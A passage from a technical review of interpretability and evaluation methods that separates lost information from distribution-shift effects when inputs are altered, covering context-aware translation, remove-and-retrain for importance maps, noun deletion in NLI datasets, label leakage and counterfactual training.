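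Li and colleagues concluded that the second encoder mostly added noise, which made the models less likely to overfit. They tested this in three further ways. When they switched off the context encoder after training, the English to German score stayed at 31.0 in the system shown in the table and rose from 30.7 to 31.1 in a second design. Adding random noise to a model without context raised its score from 30.2 to 30.9, slightly above the 30.7 that the second design reached with real context. The benefit of random context gradually shrank as the collections grew from 500,000 to 5 million sentence pairs, as expected if the benefit came from reducing overfitting.

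The encoder result is convincing because removing the context did not lower performance, even though removing something from a trained model normally risks harm from distribution shift as well as from lost information. The researchers had first trained each model on single sentences and only then added the context encoder, so translating without context was not a new task. The random-context models also went through both stages of training, so extra training can't explain why real context did no better than random words.

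Comparing a model trained with context to one trained without it can mislead, even though neither is tested on unfamiliar input, because the extra input may have improved training without providing any useful information. For language models like those of O'Connor and Andreas, a control for this would be a model trained with unrelated text in the older 512 tokens. If it beat the no-information model, part of the gain attributed to usable information would be a training effect.

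A system could use context well for pronouns and hardly gain any BLEU points, though, because a wrong pronoun changes only one word in a sentence. *A Case Study on Context Encoding* (2023) applies the random-context control to a test set of German pronouns, and reports that systems with two encoders still translate pronouns well when the context is random. Its analysis of the encoder's output nevertheless suggests that the encoder may do more than generate noise, and a mixture of real and random context worked better than the other settings. *A Case Study on Context-Aware Neural Machine Translation with Multi-Task Learning* (2024) trains some models on random context and tests them with real context, and does the reverse with others. Training on random context made the models more robust. This robustness is useful in a translation service, but one would also expect it from a model that has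 learned to make little use of its context.

### One model with and without context

Two separately trained models can differ in many ways besides the context they receive. Fernandes, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, avoided this by using a single model for both measurements. Their measure, conditional cross-mutual information or CXMI, is

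CXMI = average loss without context − average loss with context

where the model has the sentence to be translated in both cases. Suppose it gives "sie" a probability of 20% when it sees only the sentence about the lamb, and 80% when it also sees the sentence about the Church. The context is then worth ln 4, or 1.39 nats, for that word.

If the model had always trained with context, leaving the context out would be unfamiliar, and the formula could not separate that effect from the loss of information. Fernandes and colleagues therefore randomly varied the number of context sentences during training, up to four, so that the model learned to translate with different amounts. Because the architecture, training and random initialization are the same, any difference in loss has to come from the context. *When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021) extends the measure to single sentences and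 words, and *Context-aware Neural Machine Translation for English-Japanese Business Scene Dialogues* (2023) applies it to other kinds of context, such as who is speaking.

In English to German translation, the first context sentence gave the biggest gain, and each further sentence added less. Earlier sentences of the translation helped more than earlier sentences of the original. For models trained only on the smaller dataset of about 200,000 sentence pairs, more context from the original sometimes reduced the benefit. Larger models first trained on 82 million sentence pairs made almost no use of earlier sentences from the original.

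Fernandes and colleagues also found evidence for the suspicion about two encoders. On the German pronoun test, where guessing among three pronouns gives 33%, a model without context scored 42.96%. A model that read the previous translated sentence through a second encoder did no better, at 42.85%, while one that read the same sentence joined to its ordinary input scored 57.36%. The researchers then hid random words of the current sentence during training to make the models rely more on the context. With a fifth of the words hidden, the two-encoder model's score rose to 47.57% and the joined-input model's to 60.72%. BLEU also rose, but it rose almost as much for a model without context, so most of that improvement was again a training effect.

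CXMI is narrower than usable information. It measures how much one model gains from the context, and a model trained on several context lengths may use each of them less well than a model trained on that length alone. A CXMI near zero can mean that the context contains nothing useful or that the model never learned to use it. The second encoder's failure on pronouns is a clear case of the latter, because the context contained the answer and another model used it.

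The variation in training is essential, as a recent experiment on larger models shows. In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Eight documents came before each question. In some runs all eight were from the same subject as the question, and in others none were. Models trained with relevant documents did better than the others when the test documents supported the right answer, but worse when there were no documents, because they had learned to look answers up instead of storing them.

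Removing the documents from such a model's context would overstate their value, because a model trained without relevant documents could have answered more of the questions by itself. The context length used in the original training also affects performance. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models of 20 to 750 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of books, changing only the length of the context window. Performance on language modelling tests was best at around 8,192 tokens and got worse with longer windows. Substituting a model trained on very long contexts for one trained on short ones could therefore change the results by itself.

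Ordinary language models need no special training to handle truncated contexts. Cífka and Liutkus point out that developers usually join all their training documents together and cut the result into pieces of a fixed length, often 1,024 or 2,048 tokens. Most pieces start in the middle of a document, so the model is trained to predict words without the earlier text. Truncated contexts at test time therefore resemble its training data, and the same model can be used to measure the loss on both short and long contexts. Models whose training data began only at the starts of documents would need some fine-tuning first. This approach doesn't extend to shuffling or deletion, because cutting documents into pieces never produces either.

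### Larger models

No one appears to have repeated O'Connor and Andreas's experiment with a much larger model. Their design requires training a new model for every alteration, which is practical with 100 million words of Wikipedia but takes an enormous amount of compute with trillions of tokens. Putting a few altered examples in the prompt would take far less compute than retraining, but Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that altered examples didn't help more consistently than clean ones.

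Fine-tuning is a compromise, and the closest large-scale relative of the 2021 experiment uses it. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, fine-tuned models with up to 14 billion parameters on about 10 million words of altered English and tested them on text altered in the same way. For several alterations that follow a fixed rule, the gap between altered and normal text became smaller as the models grew. Random shuffling was different:

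| Model | Perplexity, normal order | Perplexity, random order | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 23.24 | 42.73 | 84% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 4.40 | 8.44 | 92% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 2.71 | 3.62 | 34% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 2.47 | 3.44 | 39% |

The remaining gap has a simpler explanation than the one Jia and colleagues give, which is that random shuffling destroys meaning. The words to be predicted were shuffled too, whereas O'Connor and Andreas shuffled only the older text. Ten different words can be arranged in 10!, or about 3.6 million, orders. If the order is random, no model can do better than to treat them all as equally likely, which adds ln(10!), or 15.1 nats, to the loss from predicting which ten words appear. In normal English, grammar and sense rule out most of those orders, so the order adds much less. The gap is the loss a model avoids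 by knowing English word order, and a better model avoids more. The larger Qwen model did improve on shuffled text, from 3.62 to 3.44, but it improved more on normal text.

Yang and colleagues avoided perplexity for a related reason, because their alterations changed how predictable the text itself was. The same caution applies to *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025), which compares GPT-2 models trained on normal and shuffled or reversed versions of nine languages. In such studies, a higher loss on altered text does not necessarily mean that an altered context is less useful.

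In translation, too, it remains unclear how much context helps, even with larger models. *DocHPLT* (2025) describes models fine-tuned on single sentences, on chunks of 2, 5 or 10 sentences, or on whole documents. Training on whole documents consistently gave worse results than training on 10 sentences. A separate test set, WMT24++, showed no clear trend, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model translated English to Malayalam and English to Urdu better when trained on single sentences than on longer contexts. The researchers suspect that differences in document length caused this. If so, some of the models were translating texts of a length they had not trained on.

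## Classifiers retrained on damaged inputs

A classifier only has to choose among a few labels, so it takes far less training than a language model. Researchers have therefore used classifiers to apply the train-and-test design to many more alterations. The best-known version comes from image recognition, where unfamiliar input caused most of the loss in performance.

### Remove and retrain

An importance method gives each part of an input a score for how much it contributed to a model's answer. For an image, the result is a map with one score per pixel. Different methods produce different maps, and nobody knows the right one, so researchers need a way to grade them. The cheap test is to erase the highest-scoring pixels and see how far the model's accuracy falls. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Sara Hooker and three colleagues at Google objected that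 accuracy might fall because the model had never seen images with pixels missing. Their alternative, remove-and-retrain, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the original images.
2. Score every pixel of every image, in the training set as well as the test set.
3. Replace a fixed percentage of the highest-scoring pixels in each image with the average colour.
4. Train a new classifier on the altered training images, starting from random weights.
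5. Measure the new classifier's accuracy on the altered test images.

The Google researchers replaced 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels and trained five networks for each setting. They also replaced pixels at random for comparison. A good importance method should find the pixels that matter, so replacing those pixels should lower accuracy more than replacing random ones.

Random replacement also shows how large the effect of distribution shift can be. A network trained on intact images correctly classified 76.68% of test images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. When the researchers replaced 90% of the pixels at random, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing. Networks trained on images with 90% of the pixels replaced reached 63.53%. Of the total drop of 76.2 percentage points, lost information therefore accounted for 13.2 and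 distribution shift for 63.0. Testing only the original network would wrongly suggest that a random tenth of the pixels is almost useless for classification, although it is enough to classify most of the photographs.

Retraining also changed the assessment of the importance methods. Three popular methods did no better than random choice. Only two techniques clearly beat it. Both combine 15 noisy versions of an importance map, one by squaring them and the other by taking their variance.

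The researchers checked their procedure on artificial data for which they knew the right answer. Each example was a list of 16 numbers, x, built as

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10

where z is a random signal, and the label is 1 if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The list a is zero except in its first four places, so only four of the 16 numbers contain the signal. The disturbance η affects all 16 to varying degrees, set by the list d, and ε is a little separate noise in each. The researchers trained a linear model and then removed the numbers in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 that lack the signal. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the 12 had been important. With retraining, it did not fall until all 12 were gone.

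The Google researchers took this as evidence that retraining corrects a misleading test, but the formula allows another explanation of the early fall. The best linear model gives the 12 numbers weight because it can use them to estimate the disturbance η and subtract it from the other four. When the 12 are removed, the subtraction goes wrong. A retrained model can cancel η using the other four alone, but the original model relied on the 12, much as the title model relied on "Mrs" even though "actress" would have worked as well. Retraining shows that a model can do without the 12 numbers, but it doesn't show that the original model ignored them.

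### Nouns removed from sentence pairs

*NLI Data Sanity Check* (Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues, 2021) used a similar design for text, but to evaluate datasets instead of importance methods. Its main dataset was MNLI, which has 433,000 pairs of English sentences. A model has to decide whether the first sentence (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. The researchers deleted every word of a given class, such as all the nouns, and fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, on what remained. Without its nouns, one pair reads "To be sure, not all are" and "Every single is a", and BERT correctly labelled it a contradiction.

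They trained models on clean text and on altered text, then tested each model on both. This design includes the evaluation-only and train-and-test designs, along with a model trained on altered text and tested on clean text. Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2022) extended it to eight tasks from the GLUE collection and eight word classes in *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?*, using RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT.

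In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis repeated the noun deletions for five of these tasks and averaged three training runs. The last two columns below show the two parts of each drop, calculated from their scores.

| Task | Clean | Nouns removed in testing only | Nouns removed in training and testing | Lost information | Shift cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI: does one sentence imply or contradict another? | 87.8 | 72.8 | 77.7 | 10.1 | 4.9 |
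| CoLA: is a sentence grammatically acceptable? | 58.8 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 23.9 | 19.6 |
| STS-B: how similar are two sentences? | 89.9 | 55.8 | 63.3 | 26.6 | 7.5 |
| RTE: does one sentence imply another? | 70.8 | 54.0 | 56.7 | 14.1 | 2.7 |
| MRPC: are two sentences paraphrases? | 88.1 | 79.6 | 82.3 | 5.8 | 2.7 |

The MNLI and RTE scores are percentages of correct answers. CoLA and STS-B use correlations between the model's answers and the human ones, multiplied by 100, so a score of 0 means no correlation. MRPC uses F1, which penalizes both missed paraphrases and false alarms. Points on different scales are not comparable, but the proportions within each row are informative.

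On MNLI, 10.1 of the 15.0 lost points remained after retraining, so about two thirds of the drop was lost information. On STS-B the share was 78%, as expected, since nouns carry much of what a sentence is about. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis write that training on altered data "recovers most of the loss", but in their table, retraining recovered only between 16% (RTE) and 45% (CoLA) of the drop on altered test text. Their phrase fits only the models trained without nouns and tested on normal sentences, which scored 85.8 on MNLI, 2.0 points below the clean-trained models.

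In the CoLA experiment, the researchers kept the original labels after deleting the nouns, even though the deletion makes almost any acceptable sentence ungrammatical. A model trained on clean text is marked wrong when it correctly rejects one of these damaged sentences. The retrained model instead learns to guess whether the sentence was acceptable before the deletion. Some of the 19.6 points attributed to distribution shift therefore reflect this change of task rather than the unfamiliarity of the text.

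The loss from distribution shift was larger in two tasks on which Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did not retrain classifiers. Talman and colleagues (2022) found that removing the nouns from pairs of questions lowered accuracy at spotting duplicates from 91.3% to 72.6%, and that retraining raised it to 84.2%. Distribution shift therefore accounted for 11.6 of the 18.8 lost points, and for 11.0 of 21.6 points when the task was deciding whether a sentence answers a question. No fixed correction, such as subtracting a third from every drop measured without retraining, would work across tasks.

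The share of an accuracy drop that comes from distribution shift also varies with the word classes removed, so a single correction would not work for all of them. In 2021 experiments by Talman and colleagues with BERT on MNLI, removing determiners such as "the" lowered accuracy by 4.4 points without retraining and 2.4 with it, so distribution shift accounted for nearly half of the drop. Keeping only nouns and verbs lowered accuracy by 30.8 points without retraining and 22.4 with it, so shift accounted for about a quarter.

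The reproduction also shows how unreliable a split can be when it depends on one training run. The 2022 paper reports an RTE accuracy on altered text of 53.8% for the clean-trained model and 47.3% for the model trained on altered text. This gives a shift cost of minus 6.5 points, which would mean that training on altered text made the model worse at handling it. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis noticed that 131 of the 277 test items, or 47.3%, have the label "entailment". The retrained model had probably failed to learn and given that answer every time. None of their three new runs did so, and the shift cost rose to 2.7 points, though that is a difference of only seven to eight answers.

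In all these experiments, "retraining" means fine-tuning. RoBERTa had already been trained on a huge amount of ordinary English text, whereas the Google researchers trained each image network from scratch. This earlier training presumably explains why a RoBERTa model fine-tuned without nouns still handles normal sentences so well. It may also mean that three passes through the altered training data do not fully adapt the model. If so, the table overstates the lost information and understates the effect of the distribution shift.

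Some results on altered inputs can be interpreted without retraining. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis shuffled the words in each sentence and tested clean-trained models. RoBERTa's score on STS-B fell only from 89.9 to 85.2, so losing word order can account for at most about 4.7 points. On CoLA, the same shuffling lowered the score from 58.8 to 1.7, and without retraining, that drop could reflect lost information, out-of-distribution effects, or both. Three other pretrained models, including the much newer ModernBERT, showed the same pattern on both tasks.

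### A new model in place of the original

The Google researchers accepted that retraining replaces the model under study, but argued that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed inputs were very probably useful to the original model too. This inference assumes that the original model had learned its task well, because a poorly trained model may not have used evidence that a new one would use.

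In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) keep only the highest-scoring parts of each input and fine-tune only the final layer of the original network, which turns its internal features into a label. The earlier layers stay unchanged, so the test depends on features the original model had learned. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, the procedure runs about 100 times faster than full retraining. However, it controls distribution shift less fully, because the frozen layers still receive a kind of input they were not trained on, and adjusting the final layer can only partly compensate.

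Speed matters because full retraining takes so much compute that it has been limited to small experiments, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of importance methods. The survey still counts remove-and-retrain among the more defensible tests because the method explicitly controls for distribution shift.

### Redundant inputs

A faithful importance method can score badly when inputs contain redundant cues. In the film review "The movie is great. I really liked it.", the method may correctly identify "great" as the word the original model relied on, but accuracy stays high after "great" is removed because the retrained model uses "liked" instead.

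Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) use this example in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* and fix the problem by working in rounds. They mask the most important tenth of the words, retrain, and calculate new importance scores from the retrained model before masking the next tenth. Once "great" is masked, a faithful method should pick "liked" next. On the artificial data with 16 numbers, they used the weights of a linear model as importance scores. Recalculating the scores each round gave exactly the same result as removing the numbers in the correct order, while ordinary remove-and-retrain gave a worse one.

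Recursion also made a difference on real text. In hospital records averaging about 2,200 words, which often repeat the evidence that a patient has diabetes, one simple importance method beat random masking only when the researchers used the recursive version. Masking fewer words per round exposes more redundancy. On a set of artificial stories, RoBERTa's accuracy was 65% after the researchers masked about 30 important words at once, but it fell to 30% after they masked just 10 words one at a time, recalculating the importance scores after each.

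This repair requires another training run for every round, so masking one word per round is impractical for long texts. Each round also moves the analysis further from the model under study, because later scores describe models trained only on incomplete texts. Madsen and colleagues accept that their method evaluates an architecture and a task rather than a particular trained model.

Cai and colleagues identify another way useful evidence can survive. Many importance methods give negative scores to inputs that favour a different label. Wheels in a picture of a lorry may favour "car" even more than "lorry", so they can get a negative score for "lorry". If a researcher removes the highest-scoring inputs first, the wheels remain after everything else has gone, and the retrained classifier can use them to recognise lorries. Ranking inputs by the absolute value of their scores removes the wheels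 early. Removing inputs ranked by a working importance method should reduce accuracy more than removing inputs at random. In one test that removed 90% of each image, ranking by absolute value had this effect, with accuracy 6% below the result for random removal.

### When the gaps reveal the answer

Retraining helps a classifier handle inputs with missing parts, but the classifier may also learn to infer the label from which parts are missing. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) describes an extreme case, in which a pixel selector and a classifier were trained together. The classifier reached 96% accuracy on handwritten digits while seeing only one pixel per image, which is not enough to identify a digit. The selector had recognised the digit from the whole image and encoded it in its choice of pixel. Jethani and colleagues warn that a classifier retrained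 on such selections can learn the same code.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, show that ordinary importance maps have the same problem. Suppose a classifier has to decide whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A good importance map covers the object, so the researcher replaces the whole object with a grey patch. The patch is on the same side as the object was, so a retrained classifier can still score 100%, as if nothing had been removed.

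To analyse this, let C be the label, x′ the altered image and M the mask, meaning the pattern of removed positions. The information about the label that is left in the altered image is

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The first term is the information about the label that the surviving pixels add once the mask is known. The second is the information about the label in the mask alone. The third is the information about the label that the mask would still add once the altered image is known. With a grey patch, the surviving pixels add nothing, the mask fully determines the side, and the image already shows the mask. The sum is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, which is all the information needed to identify one of two equally likely sides. If the researcher could fill the hole undetectably, the third term would be 1 bit and the sum would be 0.

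The leak is large in practice. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, without pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on complete images.

They make the removed pixels harder to detect by estimating each one from its eight neighbours, giving direct neighbours twice the weight of diagonal ones, and adding a little noise. Before this change, ranking eight importance methods by removing the most important pixels first gave results unrelated to those from removing the least important first, with a correlation of −0.01. Afterwards the correlation was 0.61. Retraining also became nearly unnecessary. When the most important pixels were removed first, the correlation between rankings with and without retraining was 0.15 with a fixed fill colour and 0.84 with the new filling. Testing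 one method without retraining took 33 seconds, compared with 65 minutes for remove-and-retrain. The gentler alteration had reduced the distribution shift, so there was less for retraining to correct. However, the technique relies on neighbouring pixels having similar colours, and the words on either side of a gap can't be averaged in the same way. Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, point out that it works only for images.

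The leak takes a worse form in text. When researchers evaluate importance methods, they usually calculate the scores for the correct label. Madsen and colleagues imagine a method that scores the word "and" highly in positive film reviews but not in negative ones. After masking, "and" appears only in negative reviews, so any review that contains it must be negative. Masking has added information that the original text lacked, because the choice of words to mask depended on the correct label. Accuracy can then rise as more words are masked, and Madsen and colleagues saw small rises of this kind, mostly on artificial stories. Further rounds of masking remove some of these clues.

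*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) gives a formal test for such leaks. A selection method leaks if knowing which inputs it selected changes the probability of a label. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that using the model's predicted label instead of the correct one does not solve the problem, because the selection can still reveal the prediction. Methods that do not depend on any label are safer, and the same paper proves that the inputs they select can never predict better than the full set. Jethani and colleagues instead train the evaluating model on randomly masked inputs, so that it has no opportunity to learn a connection between masks and labels.

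Deleting all the nouns avoids the worse form, because the rule depends only on the text and cannot add information about the label. The milder form remains possible, because "The of saving" still shows roughly where the nouns were. The measured loss therefore covers the nouns themselves but not the sentence structure around them.

### Better grades for blurred maps

In a critique that first appeared in 2023, Song and colleagues object to using retrained accuracy to grade importance maps. The data processing inequality implies that blurring a map without using the model or the image cannot add information about the model, so a fair test should not consistently score the blurred map higher.

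Remove-and-retrain can give an uninformative importance map a better grade than an informative one, as a small example shows. Each input consists of two coin flips, and the label is the result of the first. The informative map points to the first coin half of the time and to the second coin the other half, depending on the model. Removing the coin it points to leaves the first coin visible in half of the cases, so the best retrained classifier is right 75% of the time. A map that always points to the first coin contains no information about the model, but it gets the better grade because removing that coin every time reduces accuracy to 50%.

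Song and colleagues got the same result on real images. They blurred the maps from several importance methods on three datasets, and blurring improved the grade in 76 of 81 cases. Under the hole-filling procedure of Rong and colleagues, blurring improved the grade in 78 of 81 cases, so hiding the mask does not solve this problem.

The explanation is that masks of the same area can remove different amounts of information. When the researchers replaced a random half of the pixels in photographs of birds, retrained networks still identified the species correctly 71% of the time. When they replaced one random rectangle of the same area, accuracy fell to 28%. Scattered pixels are easy to infer from their neighbours, while a rectangle can hide a bird's whole head. Blurred maps produce larger patches and so remove more information. Across importance methods, the smoothness of the mask accounted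 for 82% to 95% of the variation in retrained accuracy. Song and colleagues recommend reporting smoothness alongside the grades.

Under this critique, lost information still measures what an alteration removes, since the rectangle did remove more than the scattered pixels. But a large loss does not show that an importance map describes the model well. Although Song and colleagues tested only images, text may behave similarly. Talman and colleagues masked one noun in each sentence from MRPC and had RoBERTa predict it. RoBERTa was right 34.1% of the time when the rest of the sentence was intact, and 14.7% when all the other nouns were missing too. Deleting scattered words may therefore remove much less information than deleting the same number from one place.

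### Shortcuts that survive the damage

A researcher can measure lost information correctly and still not learn what they wanted to know. The people who wrote the MNLI hypotheses often used words such as "not" and "never" to create contradictions. In tests by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, a simple classifier that counts words and word pairs in only the hypothesis, without the premise, gets 54.3% right, compared with 33% for guessing. Deleting nouns leaves these clues in place. An older dataset, SNLI, has the same weakness. When Madsen and colleagues masked every word of one sentence in each pair and retrained RoBERTa, its accuracy fell only from 91% to 71%. This 20-point drop is a fair estimate of how much the masked sentence helps predict SNLI's labels, but a poor guide to its role in the reasoning, because nobody can judge whether one sentence follows from another without reading both.

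Retraining can strengthen this effect. In 2021, Talman and colleagues were surprised to find that models trained on altered pairs did better on those pairs than models trained on clean ones, and suggested that retrained models rely even more on such clues. A smaller accuracy loss from distribution shift would produce the same improvement. The crossed design cannot distinguish these explanations, because a model scores higher whether it has learned to cope with missing nouns or to look for "never".

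Some surviving clues are legitimate rather than shortcuts. The word "awful" is still good evidence of a negative opinion after the nouns are removed from a film review. Talman and colleagues used a dictionary of positive and negative words to check the 761 reviews that RoBERTa classified correctly without nouns. In 383 of them, the remaining words indicated the correct label.

One check is to repeat the deletions on a dataset with fewer shortcuts, such as ANLI, whose writers composed hypotheses to fool strong models. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that a RoBERTa model trained on intact text kept 72% of its above-chance accuracy on MNLI without nouns, while a larger version trained for ANLI kept 24% on ANLI without nouns. They also wrote new sentence pairs, and large language models handled missing nouns better when the pairs imitated MNLI's style. However, they removed nouns from ANLI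 only at evaluation, and neither they nor the 2021 team tested a model trained without nouns on ANLI pairs without nouns. It is therefore unknown how much of the larger drop is due to lost information.

Another remedy is to replace chance with a higher baseline. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis recommend reporting what a model can achieve from the hypothesis alone. When RoBERTa was trained and tested on MNLI without nouns, it retained 81% of its margin over chance, but only 70% of its margin over the 54.3% accuracy that a classifier can reach using word counts from the hypothesis. Even this baseline is probably too low, since a fine-tuned model would find clues in the hypotheses that word counts miss.

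## One model trained on both clean and altered inputs

A retrained classifier shows how much useful information an altered text still contains, but it is not the model researchers want to explain. If they instead train one model on both clean and altered inputs, it can perform its ordinary task and also handle missing words. They can then run their tests on the same model they want to explain. O'Connor and Andreas did this in a limited way when they trained a model with padding in place of older text. In 2021, Hase and colleagues proposed a general version for classifiers, which they call counterfactual training.

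One model trained on both clean and altered inputs can in principle replace a separate model retrained for each subset of words that a researcher might keep. A 25-word text has 2²⁵, or about 34 million, such subsets. *Rationales for Sequential Predictions* (Vafa, Blei and colleagues, 2021) points out that a model with the lowest possible loss on randomly chosen subsets gives the true probability of each answer for every subset. A real model has limited capacity, so it may do worse on a given subset than a model trained for that subset alone.

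### Altered copies in every batch

Hase and colleagues doubled each training batch by adding an altered copy of every example that kept a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. Each copy kept the original label, even if the words that justified the label had been removed. Keeping the labels does not teach the model false confidence, because similar fragments appear with different labels and the model minimises its loss by matching its probabilities to how often each label occurs.

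The researchers trained ten BERT models in each condition, each with a different random seed, which sets the model's initial weights and the order of its training data. They removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the words from test examples. On SNLI, the older dataset of sentence pairs, counterfactual training raised accuracy on the altered inputs by up to 22.9 percentage points. This gain is an estimate of how much accuracy a model without that training loses because the altered inputs are out of distribution.

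Accuracy on clean text fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. The largest fall was 1.5 points, and on one dataset accuracy rose slightly. Most of these differences are within the margin of error.

### Five ways to remove a word

Hase and colleagues also compared five replacement functions, removing words at random in each case.

| Replacement function | What stands in place of a removed word |
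|---|---|
| Mask token | A special symbol that BERT met in pretraining, where it had to guess hidden words |
| Attention mask | The word keeps its position, but the rest of the network cannot read it |
| Slicing out | Nothing: the remaining words close up |
| Zero vector | Zeros instead of the numbers that normally represent the word |
| Marginalising | Plausible words from a second model, with the predictions averaged |

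The mask token and the attention mask harmed models trained only on clean inputs the least. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, BERT was up to 10.45 points less accurate with zero vectors than with mask tokens. Marginalising was often more than 10 points behind the best method.

The researchers did not train any models with marginalising, because it would have taken too much computation. Counterfactual training almost eliminated the differences between the other four functions, although the attention mask still beat zero vectors by 2.23 points with 80% of the words missing.

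The accuracies understate how destructive the deletions are. For each test example, the researchers drew ten random sets of words to remove and took the most common of the model's ten answers. When each version keeps 20% of the words, about 89% of the words appear in at least one of the ten, so the vote draws on much more of the text than any single altered input contains. To save computation, the researchers used only one set of removed words per example when marginalising, so that method did not get this advantage.

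### Filling the gap with plausible words

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, introduced marginalising to language tasks as a way to avoid unfamiliar inputs without changing how the model trains. To remove a word, they consider every word w that might have stood in its place and calculate

p(label | text without the word) = Σ p(label | text with w) × p(w | rest of the text)

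BERT supplies the second probability, the weight. In one example, a classifier gives "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 97.9% probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with padding lowers this to 89.0%, as if the comma were evidence of a good review. BERT's suggestions for the gap include "not", which lowers the probability to 45.7%. But "not" has a weight of only 0.002, so it lowers the average by about 0.1 percentage points. Across 500 explanations, words that the dataset labels as neutral averaged an importance score of 0.053 with marginalising and 0.175 with zeros.

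With a perfect classifier and a perfect source of replacement words, averaging the classifier's predictions over the replacements would give the best possible prediction from the remaining text. The poor result in the comparison by Hase and colleagues must therefore have practical causes. They removed up to 80% of the words, whereas Kim and colleagues replaced no more than 20% in their own evaluation because BERT gets worse at guessing words when too many are missing. With so many words removed, the replacements could add a "dull" or a "superb" that a film review's writer never used, and the average covered only ten filled-in versions.

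The voting rule could also explain much of the gap. If a classifier with two labels is right 70% of the time on one altered version of a text, a majority vote over ten versions would be right about 90% of the time, provided the answers were independent. Answers about the same sentence are not independent, so the real gain is smaller, but marginalising had no gain from voting. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against using marginalising to remove one or two words.

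A more basic problem is that other words in the context can hint at the one being replaced. In "The actress, Mrs Novak, said that she", BERT would probably replace "Mrs" with "Miss" or "Ms", because "actress" is still in the sentence. A classifier that relied entirely on titles would still predict "she", so "Mrs" would seem unimportant.

### Why a worse score can be more accurate

Many researchers grade explanations by Sufficiency. An explanation here is a small set of words that supposedly accounts for the model's answer, and

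Sufficiency = confidence given the full text − confidence given only the chosen words

where confidence is the probability that the model gives to its original answer. Hase and colleagues average the result over explanations that keep 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words. A low score is good, because it means the chosen words alone make the model nearly as confident as the full text.

Random search looks for an explanation by trying up to 1,000 random sets of words and keeping the one with the best score. On SNLI, it gave an average Sufficiency of −1.54 percentage points for clean-trained models and 15.38 for models with counterfactual training. The clean-trained models were therefore slightly more confident, on average, when given a few words than when given the whole text.

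The negative score probably comes from combining search with unfamiliar input. An SNLI pair has about 25 words, so an explanation that keeps 5% has two. Random search tries nearly all of the 300 possible two-word choices. A clean-trained model has never learned how much confidence to assign to two isolated words, and the search is likely to find a pair that produces a near-certain prediction. A model with counterfactual training has learned from many such fragments that they usually don't determine the answer. Hase and colleagues therefore warn against choosing clean-trained models on the grounds that they seem easier to explain.

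The 16.9-point difference does not isolate the effect of distribution shift, because the two kinds of model may also rely on different words. It is also much larger than the differences on the other five datasets, where Sufficiency changed by less than 5 points. In four of those five, each example includes a question or claim that the researchers never removed, so the altered inputs may have been closer to the training data.

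### Whether a single model leaves anything ambiguous

Hase and colleagues argue that when a single trained model's accuracy drops, the only cause is the change to its input. This is true, but replacing a word changes the input in two ways, by removing the original word and by adding a replacement. Their own comparison separates these effects without a second model. They removed the same words from the same positions and tested the same BERT models, yet accuracy differed by up to 10.45 points depending on whether zero vectors or mask tokens replaced the words. The missing words cannot explain that difference. It therefore makes sense to ask how much of one model's drop comes from the replacement, although there is no exact answer without a perfectly neutral one.

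Hase and colleagues have another reason for avoiding out-of-distribution inputs. A model's response to them depends largely on the random seed and on the model's untrained tendencies, which the researchers call its prior. People expect an explanation to show how a model has learned to treat words as evidence. The researchers therefore describe explanations based on such inputs as "socially misaligned", meaning that readers think they convey something they do not.

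But seeds also affect what a model learns from ordinary text. A model may come to rely on "Mrs" or on "actress" by chance, and a good explanation should show which. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, note that two models with the same accuracy can yield contradictory explanations of the same input. The objection to seed dependence therefore applies only to responses that the training data did not shape.

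The published results give this narrower claim mixed support. If unfamiliar inputs make scores depend more on the seed, scores should vary more among clean-trained models. Hase and colleagues report 95% margins of error that cover variation among both seeds and test examples. With random search, clean-trained models have wider margins for Sufficiency on only one of the six datasets, but they have wider margins on all six for Comprehensiveness, a related score that measures how far confidence falls when the chosen words are removed. A more direct test would compare the words that each of the ten models relies on in the same text, before and after counterfactual training.

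Counterfactual training also cannot explain a model that already exists. Like retraining, it could teach a model that used only "Mrs" to use "actress" as well, so the results would describe only the new model. The method suits developers who are willing to deploy that new model, but not auditors who have to assess an existing one.

### Masked fine-tuning and a test for familiar inputs

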